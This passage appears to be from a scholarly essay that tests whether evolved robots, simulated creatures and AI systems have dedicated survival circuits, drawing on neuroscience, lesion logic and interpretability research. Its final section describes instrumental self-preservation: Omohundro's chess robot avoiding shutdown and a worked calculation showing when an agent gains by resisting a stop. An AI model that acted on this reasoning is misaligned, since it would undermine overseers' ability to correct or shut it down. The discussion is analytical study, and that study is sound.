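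The third position is that having a survival circuit is only a disposition, a tendency of the whole system to respond to threats in certain ways. Similarly, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and we can know this even if we know nothing about its molecules. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated many words for mental states as describing dispositions.

The dispositional reading is convenient for machines, because a tester can apply it without access to a model's weights. The tester can also make it quite demanding by requiring that the creature would still flee if capture became harmless, that it would eat less while the predator was near, and so on through all the tests of behaviour. But however long the list, the tester can't use it to predict what would happen if someone altered the creature's insides, or to work out which part to alter to stop it fleeing. The reading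 also can't explain why the creature flees. Saying that it flees because it is disposed to flee is no better than the explanation given by a medical candidate in a play by Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". LeDoux calls survival circuits "devices", so the dispositional reading gives up part of what he meant.

### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver offered a test for whether something belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. It must be part of the system, intervening on it must change the behaviour, and intervening on the behaviour must change it. Craver calls this two-way relation mutual manipulability.

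Each direction of the test excludes some parts. A robot's warning light may come on whenever the robot flees, but smashing the light doesn't affect the fleeing, so the light is excluded. A rat's heart seems to pass in both directions, because stopping it ends the freezing and a threat changes its rate. Craver answers that a part's effects must also be specific. Stopping the heart ends everything the rat does, so the heart is a background condition for freezing. This is why the scoring table requires interventions that change the response selectively.

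Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can change a behaviour without also changing some of the parts that produce it. To make a mouse flee, an experimenter shows it a threat, and the threat acts on the mouse's neurons before the mouse moves. Experiments in the second direction may therefore show only that threats affect neurons. An experimenter can instead keep the threat the same and compare the trials in which the animal flees with those in which it doesn't. This comparison provides a correlation rather than the result of an intervention, but it is quite informative when combined with evidence from the first direction.

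### A threshold between two parts of the midbrain

Animals don't always flee as soon as they detect a predator. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* credits Ydenberg and Dill with pointing out that much of the earlier research had treated detecting a threat and starting to flee as one event. If the two are separate, something has to determine when the threat is serious enough to flee.

In 2018 Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues looked for the place in the brain where mice decide whether to flee. They showed mice dark, expanding spots that resembled an approaching bird of prey. When the spots had higher contrast, the mice fled more often, sooner and faster. This behaviour fitted well with a model in which a mouse flees once the threat level passes a threshold, and flees faster the further the level exceeds it.

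In the recordings, activity in the deep layers of the medial superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives visual signals, varied with how conspicuous the threat was. Excitatory neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, the region at the end of LeDoux's odour route, became active only when the mouse fled, not when it ran equally fast while foraging. After repeated threats, some mice began to flee with no spot in view, and activity in the colliculus predicted these escapes better than chance about 2 seconds in advance.

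The first region, the colliculus, connects directly to the second, but the synapses are weak and often fail. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Fright and flight* (2018), this unreliability creates the threshold. Brief or faint signals get lost, and only strong, sustained activity drives the neurons in the second region.

Evans and colleagues then intervened on each part:

- When they stimulated either region with light, mice fled although nothing threatened them. Stimulating the colliculus no longer worked once a drug had silenced the periaqueductal gray.
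- When they silenced the colliculus with the drug, mice lost their defensive responses to the spot. When they silenced the dorsal periaqueductal gray, mice froze instead of fleeing. Neither treatment changed how fast the mice ran while exploring.
- When they weakened the synapses between the two regions, cutting transmission by about 71 percent, the spot no longer made mice flee. Doubling the strength or frequency of stimulation in the colliculus did not restore the escapes.

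The experiments on the synapses used only three to five mice each, but their results agree with all the other findings. Few behaviours have stronger evidence for a local mechanism.

However, mice without a working dorsal periaqueductal gray still froze, so this local mechanism controls escape rather than defence in general. A periaqueductal neuron that took part in escapes was active in only 28 percent of trials on average. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes later recordings from Branco's laboratory in which some of these cells fired at a threat whether or not the mouse fled, and the number that fired determined whether it ran. So even this local circuit is a population of cells, with different members active each time.

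### The network around it

Other parts of the brain can change an escape. Evans and colleagues found that mice with a silenced amygdala or visual cortex still fled, but less vigorously. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* notes that the superior colliculus also influences escape through a dopamine-producing area that projects to the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, and that the colliculus receives input from the visual, retrosplenial and prefrontal cortex.

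Experience can act through these inputs. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, mice that had received an inescapable shock began to flee while the threat was farther away. In recordings of 1,395 units from the colliculus of 31 mice, most units linked to acceleration fired before the mouse sped up. Three weeks after the shock, they fired even earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An intralayer microcircuit in the temporal association cortex underlies sensory-induced escape*, locate another contributor in the cortex, far from the midbrain.

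These findings don't contradict the threshold study. Changing a region that makes escape faster or more likely changes the behaviour, which meets the first half of Craver's test, but the region may only adjust the threshold. The evidence fits a wide network with a bottleneck better than it fits a purely local or purely distributed circuit. Whether the circuit looks local therefore depends on which response the tester picks. The decision to run has a bottleneck, but LeDoux notes that predator odours and learned threats take different routes through the brain, so defence as a whole probably doesn't.

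### What a lesion can show

Researchers have long inferred the function of a brain region from what an animal or a patient can no longer do without it. If damage impairs one ability and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. Such a result may only mean that the impaired ability is harder, so any damage would impair it first.

In a double dissociation, each of two tasks survives damage that impairs the other. This is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, because one task being harder can't explain both results. The patients LeDoux cites, with damage to the amygdala or the hippocampus, are an example.

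A double dissociation doesn't prove that each task has its own module, though people usually conclude that it does. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged an artificial network he had trained to map written words to their meanings. All words used both of its pathways, and neither abstract nor concrete words had a module of their own. Yet damage to the direct pathway mostly impaired abstract words, while severe damage to the second pathway, which cleaned up the first meaning the network produced, mostly impaired concrete ones. Concrete words had more features in their meanings, so they benefited more from the cleanup.

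Selecting cases makes this problem worse. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, keeps the few whose only fault is in the display, and discards the many with mixed faults. Anyone who looks through enough damaged systems for an isolated fault will find some that have one.

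### Transistors for Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how far such methods can mislead by applying them to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A simulation reproduced all 3,510 of the chip's transistors accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

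Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only one. By the logic of lesion studies, the chip seems to contain transistors for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

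The chip has no transistors dedicated to a particular game. Its transistors make up simple devices such as adders, which sum binary numbers. Removing a transistor stops any game that relies on the operation it performs, while games that don't need that operation still run. A transistor that only one of the three tested games needs might also be needed by a fourth. Better data wouldn't have helped, because the experiment had perfect control over the damage and no noise. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation over and over.

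Suppose disabling one component of a robot stops it from dodging predators but leaves its foraging intact. The component may be devoted to defence, or it may control sharp turns, which foraging didn't require. The tester should add a task that needs the same movement without the threat, such as chasing food that darts sideways. If the robot can still catch the food with the component disabled, the component does something more specific than controlling sharp turns.

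Evans and colleagues used this type of control when they compared escapes with ordinary running. That makes the regions they studied much better candidates for an escape circuit than any transistor is for a Donkey Kong circuit.

Jonas and Kording also reasonably argue that knowing where a function resides is not the same as understanding it. But the criterion of an identifiable circuit doesn't require that understanding. A tester can establish that some organization links threats to responses before anyone has worked out how it computes.

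### Networks that compensate

Removing a part can also have too little effect, because something else may take over its function. Artificial networks can compensate without further training.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". They found a few attention heads (components that move information between words) that copied the right name to the output. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little until then copied the name instead.

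Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation between whole layers in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with damage.

A backup component affects behaviour only when the main component is gone, so disabling the backup alone changes nothing, and in Craver's test it appears to play no part. A tester should therefore record the rest of the network during each ablation, then disable any components that became more active as well. It also helps to replace a component's activity with its average value rather than zero, because zero may put the network into a state that never normally occurs and disrupt behaviour for unrelated reasons.

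The opposite mistake is to assume that a mechanism is gone because the behaviour has stopped. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, if further training stops an agent from fleeing, its defence circuit may be intact but no longer able to affect its actions.

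### Does each neuron have one job?

A local circuit would be easier to find in a network if individual neurons had clear functions. For years most researchers doubted that they did. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not the natural units for understanding a network. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

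Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original findings. He now thinks most neurons that seem mixed branched out from one function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing.

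Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, soon supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among the specialized neurons of a related model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Written descriptions of single neurons let another model predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as compared with random text. Some neurons had several unrelated functions.

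Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic), studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

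Critics have questioned both the evidence and its importance. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, or piece of text, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

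Most of this dispute is about whether neurons are readable, and a readable neuron needn't belong to a local circuit. Shone and Dunlap's facts are both readable and distributed. A neuron with one job may also serve many behaviours. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the name "John" both when the model is writing about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is writing about the author of the fourth Gospel. Similarly, a neuron that adds "run" might be active when an agent meets a wolf and when it describes a marathon. It would have a single job in Cammarata's sense, but it would be no more specific to defence than an adder is to Donkey Kong.

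If Cammarata is right, the main benefit for a tester is that distributed circuits become easier to trace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing circuits through individual neurons. It is still unclear where one circuit ends and the next begins, as CarolusRenniusVitellius argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026). A tester can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a behaviour first and asking only which interventions change it.

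### A decision rule

The tester begins by choosing a defensive response and a matched task that needs the same movements without a threat. The tester then uses half of the trials to search for components that seem to matter and the other half to test them, so that a chance pattern in the first half doesn't count as a result. The search has to include connections as well as parts. It also has to include combinations of components, because one may act as a backup for another.

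Suppose three agents, each with 10,000 units, escape from a predator in 95 percent of trials and catch darting food equally often. The invented figures below give their escape and catch rates after each intervention.

| Agent | Best 10 units disabled | Best 500 units disabled | Random 500 units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% and 94% | 3% and 90% | 92% and 92% |
| B | 89% and 94% | 8% and 90% | 91% and 90% |
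| C | 93% and 93% | 41% and 42% | 90% and 91% |

Agent A has a local circuit and agent B has a distributed one. In agent C, anything that makes it worse at escaping makes it equally worse at catching food. We should expect this if its defence is only a disposition of the whole agent.

The test requires activating units as well as disabling them. Activating them when no predator is present should produce the response, as stimulating the midbrain did in mice.

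| Result | Conclusion | Score for identifiable circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a small set stops the response, activating it produces the response, and the matched task is spared | Circuit | Met |
| Only a large set has these effects, and random sets of the same size do not | Distributed circuit | Met |
| The response suffers more than the matched task, but both clearly suffer | Shared machinery | Partly met |
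| Whatever stops the response harms the matched task equally, in a search able to find a circuit | Disposition only | Not met |
| The search could not have found a circuit | None | Untested |

The line between a small set and a large one is arbitrary, and the tester should draw it in advance, for example at 1 percent of the components. Its position doesn't change the score, since both results count as "met". A survival circuit must have an organization that someone can interfere with selectively, but it doesn't need a location.

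A tester can check whether a search could have found a defence circuit by planting one of known design in a copy of the system, spreading it over as many units as seems realistic, and running the same search. For much the same reason, Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. If the search misses the planted circuit, its failure to find a natural one is not evidence that none exists.

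"Disposition only" will probably be a rare result. Even Egbert and colleagues' simulated cell, which steers by its own metabolism and avoids poison without a detector for it, has a circuit for reaching better surroundings. Removing the catalyst would destroy the cell, but an experimenter could leave the metabolism alone and make the cell tumble at a constant rate. The cell would then stop avoiding poison and also stop gathering at food. So the link between catalyst and tumbling is an essential part of that circuit, and the cell has no separate circuit for defence.

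A planner may also pass. If it has a component that registers predators, disabling that component will stop it fleeing, and activating it will make it flee from nothing. This shows that its response to predators has an identifiable basis. A map of the components can't show whether the predator elicits the fleeing or the planner chooses it, so the devaluation and reversal tests are needed to settle that.

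## Applying the criteria to evolved robots and simulated creatures

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a cart with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on its own side, and the more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor runs. When a lamp is on the right, the right motor speeds up and the cart turns left, away from the lamp. It slows down in the dark. Braitenberg wrote that an observer would call this cart a coward. If the wires cross, the cart turns toward the lamp and hits it at speed, so it looks aggressive.

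*Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) describes the carts as the basis of thought experiments about how simple control systems produce behaviour. *Braitenberg Vehicles* summarizes Braitenberg's conclusion that it is much easier to build a mechanism that behaves in some way than to guess the mechanism from the behaviour. The "coward" doesn't avoid lamps reliably, because it may run into one directly ahead. It has a trigger, a response and wires that a tester could cut, but light does it no harm, so it fails the criterion of survival function for the same reason as the thermostat.

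Programmers' labels can be as misleading as observers' impressions. The simulated agents in *Emotional Responses in Artificial Agent-Based Systems* (Gonçalves, 2014) have a "desire to feed", which is the empty fraction of their energy store, and a "fear" that stops them from attacking anything stronger than themselves. This "fear" is a comparison between two strengths, though both quantities may well help an agent survive, since it dies when its energy reaches zero.

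Evolved controllers avoid the second problem, because nobody has written fear into them. The first problem remains.

### How a controller evolves

In artificial evolution, the experimenter chooses a body, a type of controller and a rule for scoring behaviour, and leaves the details of the controller to chance and selection.

1. A program creates a population of genomes, which are lists of random numbers. In the simplest case, each number sets the strength of one connection in a neural network.
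2. The program builds a network from each genome and lets it control a robot or simulated creature for a limited time.
3. A fitness rule turns what happened into a score.
4. Genomes with higher scores leave more copies. The program exchanges segments between some of the copies, changes some of their numbers slightly, and starts again with the new population.

Floreano and Keller (2010) report in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that robots can evolve within a few hundred generations to home, move without collisions, and use elaborate strategies for hunting and escaping.

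### A robot that returns to its charger

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada ran a ten-day evolutionary experiment on a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. The robot moved around a 40 by 45 centimetre walled arena in a dark room. In one corner, a tower of small lamps stood over a black patch that represented a charger. The robot's simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly when the robot drove onto the patch. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the experiment would have taken about six years with the robot's real battery.

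The network had 12 inputs: eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, one sensor for the brightness of the floor and one for the battery level. These fed five hidden units, which also received their own previous activity, and two output units set the speeds of the wheels. The genome had one number for each of the 60 connections from the inputs, the 25 among the hidden units and the 10 to the outputs, plus seven thresholds, for a total of 102. None of these numbers changed while a robot was running.

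At each step, the fitness rule gave the robot a score of

*V*(1 − *i*)

where *V* is the average speed of the wheels and *i* is the strongest reading from a proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. The robot therefore scored by driving fast and staying away from walls. Nothing in the rule rewarded charging, and steps on the black patch earned no points at all. But the program added up the points over the whole run and divided them by 150, the maximum number of steps. Suppose a robot averages 0.6 points per step. If it never recharges, it finishes with 0.6 × 50/150 = 0.2. If it lasts for all 150 steps and spends 10 of them on the patch, it finishes with 0.6 × 140/150 = 0.56.

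The population of 100 evolved for 240 generations. When the best robot of the last generation started on the patch, it left quickly and came back only when its battery was down to about a tenth, with roughly five steps of charge left. It then stayed just long enough to turn around.

Floreano and Mondada also placed this robot at four points equally far from the patch. It avoided the patch when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was nearly empty.

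One hidden unit, v_h4, seemed to be involved in this switch. Its activity stayed low during ordinary driving, then climbed from the moment the battery reached a critical level until the robot arrived at the patch. Two other units were highly active except near walls, and probably handled straight driving and obstacle avoidance.

The activity of v_h4 also varied with the robot's position and the direction it faced. Floreano and Mondada call this an internal map and compare it, in function only, to the cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire in particular places. However, they measured it while holding the feedback among the hidden units at its average value, so v_h4 could respond only to the current sensor readings. These included light readings, which varied across the arena because there was a lamp in the corner. When they switched the lamp off, the robot drove in circles in the middle of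 the arena as its battery ran down. So the "map" probably depends on the lamp and isn't a stored layout of the arena.

### Scoring the robot

The unit that must survive here is a single run of the controller, and the protected variable is the simulated battery level. Returning to the patch prolongs the run, so the behaviour meets the criterion of survival function. It also has a history of selection, since controllers that found the patch had more time to score.

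From the robot's first run, a low battery reading changes how it responds to the light, without any learning. In the scoring table's terms, this is an innate trigger produced by selection. The connections are fixed, so the robot has no established way to learn new triggers, and the score is "partly met". Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* reports that populations of these controllers adapt very rapidly to important changes in their surroundings, but this happens across generations, not within one robot's life.

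The response suits the trigger, though it isn't perfect. The robot missed the patch on its first attempt from a few starting positions, usually by a few millimetres and never by more than 3 centimetres. When Floreano and Mondada included obstacles from the beginning of evolution, the robots never learned to reach the patch regularly.

Nobody gave this robot a devaluation test, but an easy one would be to stop the black patch from refilling the battery. A robot with fixed connections would probably keep returning to the patch, like the agent with the fixed reaction in the predator example. But the feedback among its hidden units could retain some trace of a failed recharge, so the result isn't certain.

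Homing replaces the fast roaming that earns points, which is some evidence of mobilization. But the robot has no other activities to give up, and the two units for driving and avoiding walls seem to work much as before. Action readiness is untested, because the arena offers only one way to recharge. A single rule for steering by the light could produce both the direct approach and the circling in the dark, so the circling may not be a second way of searching for the charger, although it looks like one.

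The recordings make v_h4 an obvious candidate for the identifiable circuit, but Floreano and Mondada did not disable it separately. They cut all the feedback connections at once, and the robot could no longer navigate properly. We can learn little about homing from such a general failure. A tester could instead hold v_h4 at its resting level while the battery runs down. The criterion would be met if the robot still avoided the walls but no longer headed for the patch, and if raising the unit's activity sent a fully charged robot there. The network has only five hidden units, so testing every combination of them would not take long.

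### Two foods and nine traps

Seth, in *The Ecology of Action Selection*, evolved simulated animals with two needs, whereas the homing robot has only one. Each animal has one battery for grey food and another for black food. Both start at 200 and lose one unit per step, and eating refills the matching battery. The animal dies if both batteries reach zero or if it touches one of nine traps. There are three items of each food, and a life lasts at most 800 steps.

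The animal has a pair of sensors for each kind of object and two wheels. Nine links, three for each kind of object, run from the sensors on each side to the wheels. All the links are active all the time, and each wheel simply adds up what it receives. Evolution shapes how each link converts a sensor reading into an output, and also how a battery level changes the result. One of the two adjustments is

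new output = old output × (1 + α(*B* − 100)/100)

where *B* is the level of one battery and α is an evolved number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the link has twice its normal effect when the battery is full and none when it is empty. A second adjustment adds an amount that depends on the battery level and can be positive or negative, so hunger can strengthen some links while it weakens others. A link doesn't have to use the battery for the food it detects. Even a link from a trap sensor can depend on hunger.

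At every step, Seth's fitness rule adds the two battery levels and divides the sum by 400. Unlike Floreano and Mondada's rule, it directly rewards the animal for keeping its batteries full. Populations of 100 consistently produced fit animals in about 200 generations.

*Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection* reports that such direct links can support the full range of behaviour that researchers describe as action selection. Nothing in these animals compares goals, though an observer who saw one pass some grey food on its way to black food might conclude that it had chosen between two goals. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* calls this implicit selection, which can emerge from parallel channels without a higher module that decides.

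Mobilization doesn't require a central chooser, because the criterion concerns whether other activities give way. A battery level can also affect several links at once, which a simple reflex doesn't do. But only the animal's steering can change, so the criterion is only partly met.

### Prey that ignore their predator

Selection can also produce an effective defence without anything that detects danger. Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012), in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, placed 50 identical simulated prey in an arena with one predator. The prey had 12 sensors for other prey and 12 for the predator, which moved three times as fast. A prey genome's fitness was the number of its 50 copies alive at each step, summed over 2,000 steps.

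In one version of the experiment, nearby prey confused the predator. Each attack succeeded with probability 1/*A*, where *A* is the number of visible prey close to the target, including the target itself. The predator therefore always caught a lone animal it attacked, but caught one in a visible cluster of four only a quarter of the time. Olson and colleagues ran each version 180 times, for 1,200 generations per run.

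| Result in the final generation | Predator can be confused | Predator cannot be confused |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced swarms | 70% | None |
| Average number of prey close together | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Survivors out of 50 | 34.7 | 25.5 |

The swarms attracted more attacks, but so many of these failed that more prey survived.

Olson and colleagues then worked out what the evolved networks did by listing the most likely output for every combination of inputs. The prey followed one another and ignored the predator. The researchers report this for all the experiments in their results section, but for "most" strategies in their discussion. Perhaps fleeing was of little use against such a fast predator.

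Swarming serves a survival function, but these prey fail the criterion for triggers. Their sensors would have allowed them to evolve a response to the predator, but they didn't evolve one. Other prey don't count as the trigger, even though they offer safety, because the prey would follow one another just as closely if the predator had never existed. The mechanism therefore detects no challenge, which makes swarming more like a tortoise's shell than a rat's freezing. A tester who looked only at survival rates would have missed this difference.

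### Building a global state instead of evolving one

In *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability* (2014), Giske, Eliassen and colleagues built LeDoux's concepts of the "survival circuit" and "global organismic state" into a simulated population of fish. Each fish has one circuit for hunger and one for fear. The stronger of the two sets the state of the whole fish, which determines what it attends to. A hungry fish is attracted to food and treats other fish as competitors. A frightened fish avoids light, where predators can see it, and seeks company. Each fish then moves up, moves down or stays at the same depth.

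Evolution sets how strongly each fish responds to each signal. The response to a signal of strength *P* is

*R* = (*P*/*y*)^*x* / (1 + (*P*/*y*)^*x*)

where *x* and *y* are genes. The response reaches half its maximum when *P* = *y*, and *x* sets how steeply it rises. When the signal is twice as strong as *y*, the response is 0.67 if *x* is 1 and 0.94 if *x* is 4. One fish can therefore become alarmed gradually and another almost all at once.

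In the most realistic setting, Giske and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 20,000 generations. The populations ended up with similar body sizes, depths and death rates, but with different genes and different tendencies to be afraid. So even when every fish has the same two circuits, selection can produce similar results with different settings. A tester shouldn't expect two evolved defence systems to match in detail.

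Lola Cañamero's group has built something similar into robots. The robots choose what to do by combining their needs with what they can sense, and Avila-Garcia and Cañamero (2005), in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures*, added hormone-like signals that adjust this process. A simplified version shows the idea:

motivation = need × (1 + α × cue)

Suppose a robot's need for energy is 0.5 but no charger is in view, so the cue is 0. Its need for cooling is 0.4 and a cool spot is in front of it, so that cue is 1. If α is 0.1, its motivations to recharge and to cool down are 0.5 and 0.44, and it looks for a charger. If α is 1, they are 0.5 and 0.8, and it cools down. A hormone that raises α increases the robot's motivation to use every resource it can see.

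*Hedonic quality or reward?* describes an experiment with such a robot. When α was fixed, a more opportunistic robot was always more persistent. A hormone that varied α let these two tendencies change more independently. The hormone improved viability only in harder conditions. In an unchanging environment with plenty of resources, a constant high α kept the robot in the best condition.

Robots evolved in an arena as simple as Floreano and Mondada's may have faced no selection pressure for a signal that adjusts the whole system.

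Designing such a signal shows what it can do and when it helps, but not that it would arise without a designer. Another hormone study from the group, *The importance of the body in affect-modulated action selection*, pits a prey robot against a predator and treats "fear" as a change in how the prey perceives its surroundings. This change resembles the sharpened senses of a threatened animal, but it was also built in by the designers.

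### The scores for evolved systems

The fish are a mixed case, because Giske and colleagues designed the circuits and evolution only tuned them. Two of the scores follow from their equations, without an experiment. When fear is stronger than hunger, food no longer affects where the fish goes. If someone removed the fear circuit, hunger would always control the fish's behavior and it would keep feeding.

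| Criterion | Homing robot | Seth's animals | Swarming prey | Model fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival function | Met: recharging prolongs the run | Met: eating and avoiding traps prolong life | Met: swarms have more survivors | Met: darkness and company lower the risk of death |
| Function-specific triggers | Partly met: low battery, no established learning | Partly met: food and traps, no learning | Not met: they ignore the predator | Partly met: inherited responses, no learning |
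| Elicited responses | Met: it usually reaches the charger in time | Met: they approach food and avoid traps | Not met: the predator elicits nothing | Met: the fish changes depth |
| Global mobilization | Partly met: homing replaces roaming | Partly met: hunger alters several links, but only for steering | Not met: the predator changes nothing | Met, but built in |
| Action readiness | Untested: only one way to recharge | Untested: only one way to refill each battery | Not met: no action becomes more likely | Not met: changing depth is its only defence |
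| Identifiable circuit | Untested: recordings of v_h4, but no selective lesion | Untested: separate links by design | Not met: predator sensors do not affect movement | Met, but built in |

The homing robot and Seth's animals could still turn out to have minimal survival circuits. They need only pass a test of the last criterion. The prey are ruled out, even though the evidence of a survival benefit is clearest for them.

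The good scores for function and innate triggers partly result from how these experiments work. A controller earns points only while it is running, so selection favours almost anything that keeps it running. The experimenters also fix each controller's connections for life, so it can respond from the start to anything it will ever respond to. The fixed connections are also why none of these systems scores higher than "partly met" for triggers.

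Low scores for mobilization may also simply reflect how little a robot with two wheels and one task has to mobilize. A threatened rat, by comparison, can adjust its heart rate, digestion, attention and memory.

Agents can evolve more lasting changes when their task requires them. Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017), in *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model*, evolved simulated robots that had to keep or discard a series of identical objects. How many they should keep depended on whether the surroundings were safe or dangerous, and each mistake brought a shock that shortened the robot's life. The robots evolved to gather information first and then switch to an inherited pattern of behaviour that suited the surroundings. A shock could thus affect how a robot treated later, identical objects. But Pacella and colleagues had given the robots inputs that kept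 track of earlier outcomes, so the memory did not have to evolve. The robots also needed an internal sense of time to perform best.

A better test of whether mobilization can evolve would use agents with several independent activities, such as feeding, repairing themselves and exploring, and limited energy for their sensors. Threats would arrive at unpredictable times, and some would return soon after leaving. The experimenters would provide connections that could carry a shared signal but would not decide what the signal did. If a signal evolved that reduced the other activities and sharpened threat detection, it would be much stronger evidence than a state that a programmer had built in.

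### Is simulated death really death?

Floreano and Mondada's robot drew its electricity from a cable throughout the experiment, so the hardware was unaffected when its simulated battery ran out. The next controller took over a few seconds later. The score for survival function therefore applies only to a run of the controller, which ended when the simulated battery reached zero.

An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no offspring, but in Floreano and Mondada's experiment, a controller whose battery ran out kept the points it had already earned, and its genome could still be copied. The same is true of Seth's simulated animals and the swarming prey. In all three cases, an early death prevented further scoring, which made the genome less likely to be copied but didn't rule it out.

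Giske and colleagues' fish face a stricter rule. Only females that survive to the last step of their generation lay eggs, and they choose mates from the surviving males, so a fish that feeds well but dies one step early leaves no offspring. Floreano and Mondada themselves suggested dropping the fitness rule and copying the robots that lived longest. Pichler and Cañamero, in *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour*, propose a system based on natural selection in which the agents have a model metabolism.

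In all these cases, a programmer still decides when an agent is dead. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* instead looks for agents in worlds that start with only a grid of cells and local rules for updating them. An agent in such a world is a moving pattern that holds itself together. To last, it has to respond to disturbances using the same rules that formed it. If it fails, the pattern breaks up, but the cells keep updating.

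## Separating self-preservation as a means from a dedicated defence

Floreano and Mondada's robot returned to its charger because selection had favoured controllers that kept running. A machine that can plan doesn't need a history of selection to preserve itself. If it has a task to finish and can predict that being switched off would stop it from finishing, it has a reason to stay on. An observer could easily mistake this instrumental self-preservation for the work of a survival circuit. But such a planner has no mechanism dedicated to defence, and it would let itself be switched off if that served the task better.

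### Why a chess robot would protect itself

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) asks his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more chess. That is a very bad outcome by the robot's own values, so it will try to avoid being turned off, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. Omohundro thinks this holds for any sufficiently powerful system that pursues a goal, whether it runs on a neural network or a theorem prover.

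In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". To avoid being switched off, the chess robot needs only an estimate of how much chess it will play if it stays on. It doesn't need anything like hunger, which the word "drive" suggests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations. Self-preservation is the standard example.

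The robot's reasoning fits into one line. Let *V* be the value of a task, *p* the chance of success if the agent continues, *q* the chance if it stops, and *k* the cost of avoiding the stop:

net gain from avoiding the stop = *V*(*p* − *q*) − *k*

Suppose the task is worth 10. It will succeed with probability 0.9 if the agent continues and 0.2 if it stops, and avoiding the stop carries a penalty of 3. The net gain from avoiding the stop is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) − 3 = 4, so the agent should avoid it. The agent's survival has no value of its own in this calculation.

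### Gaps in the argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid being shut down.

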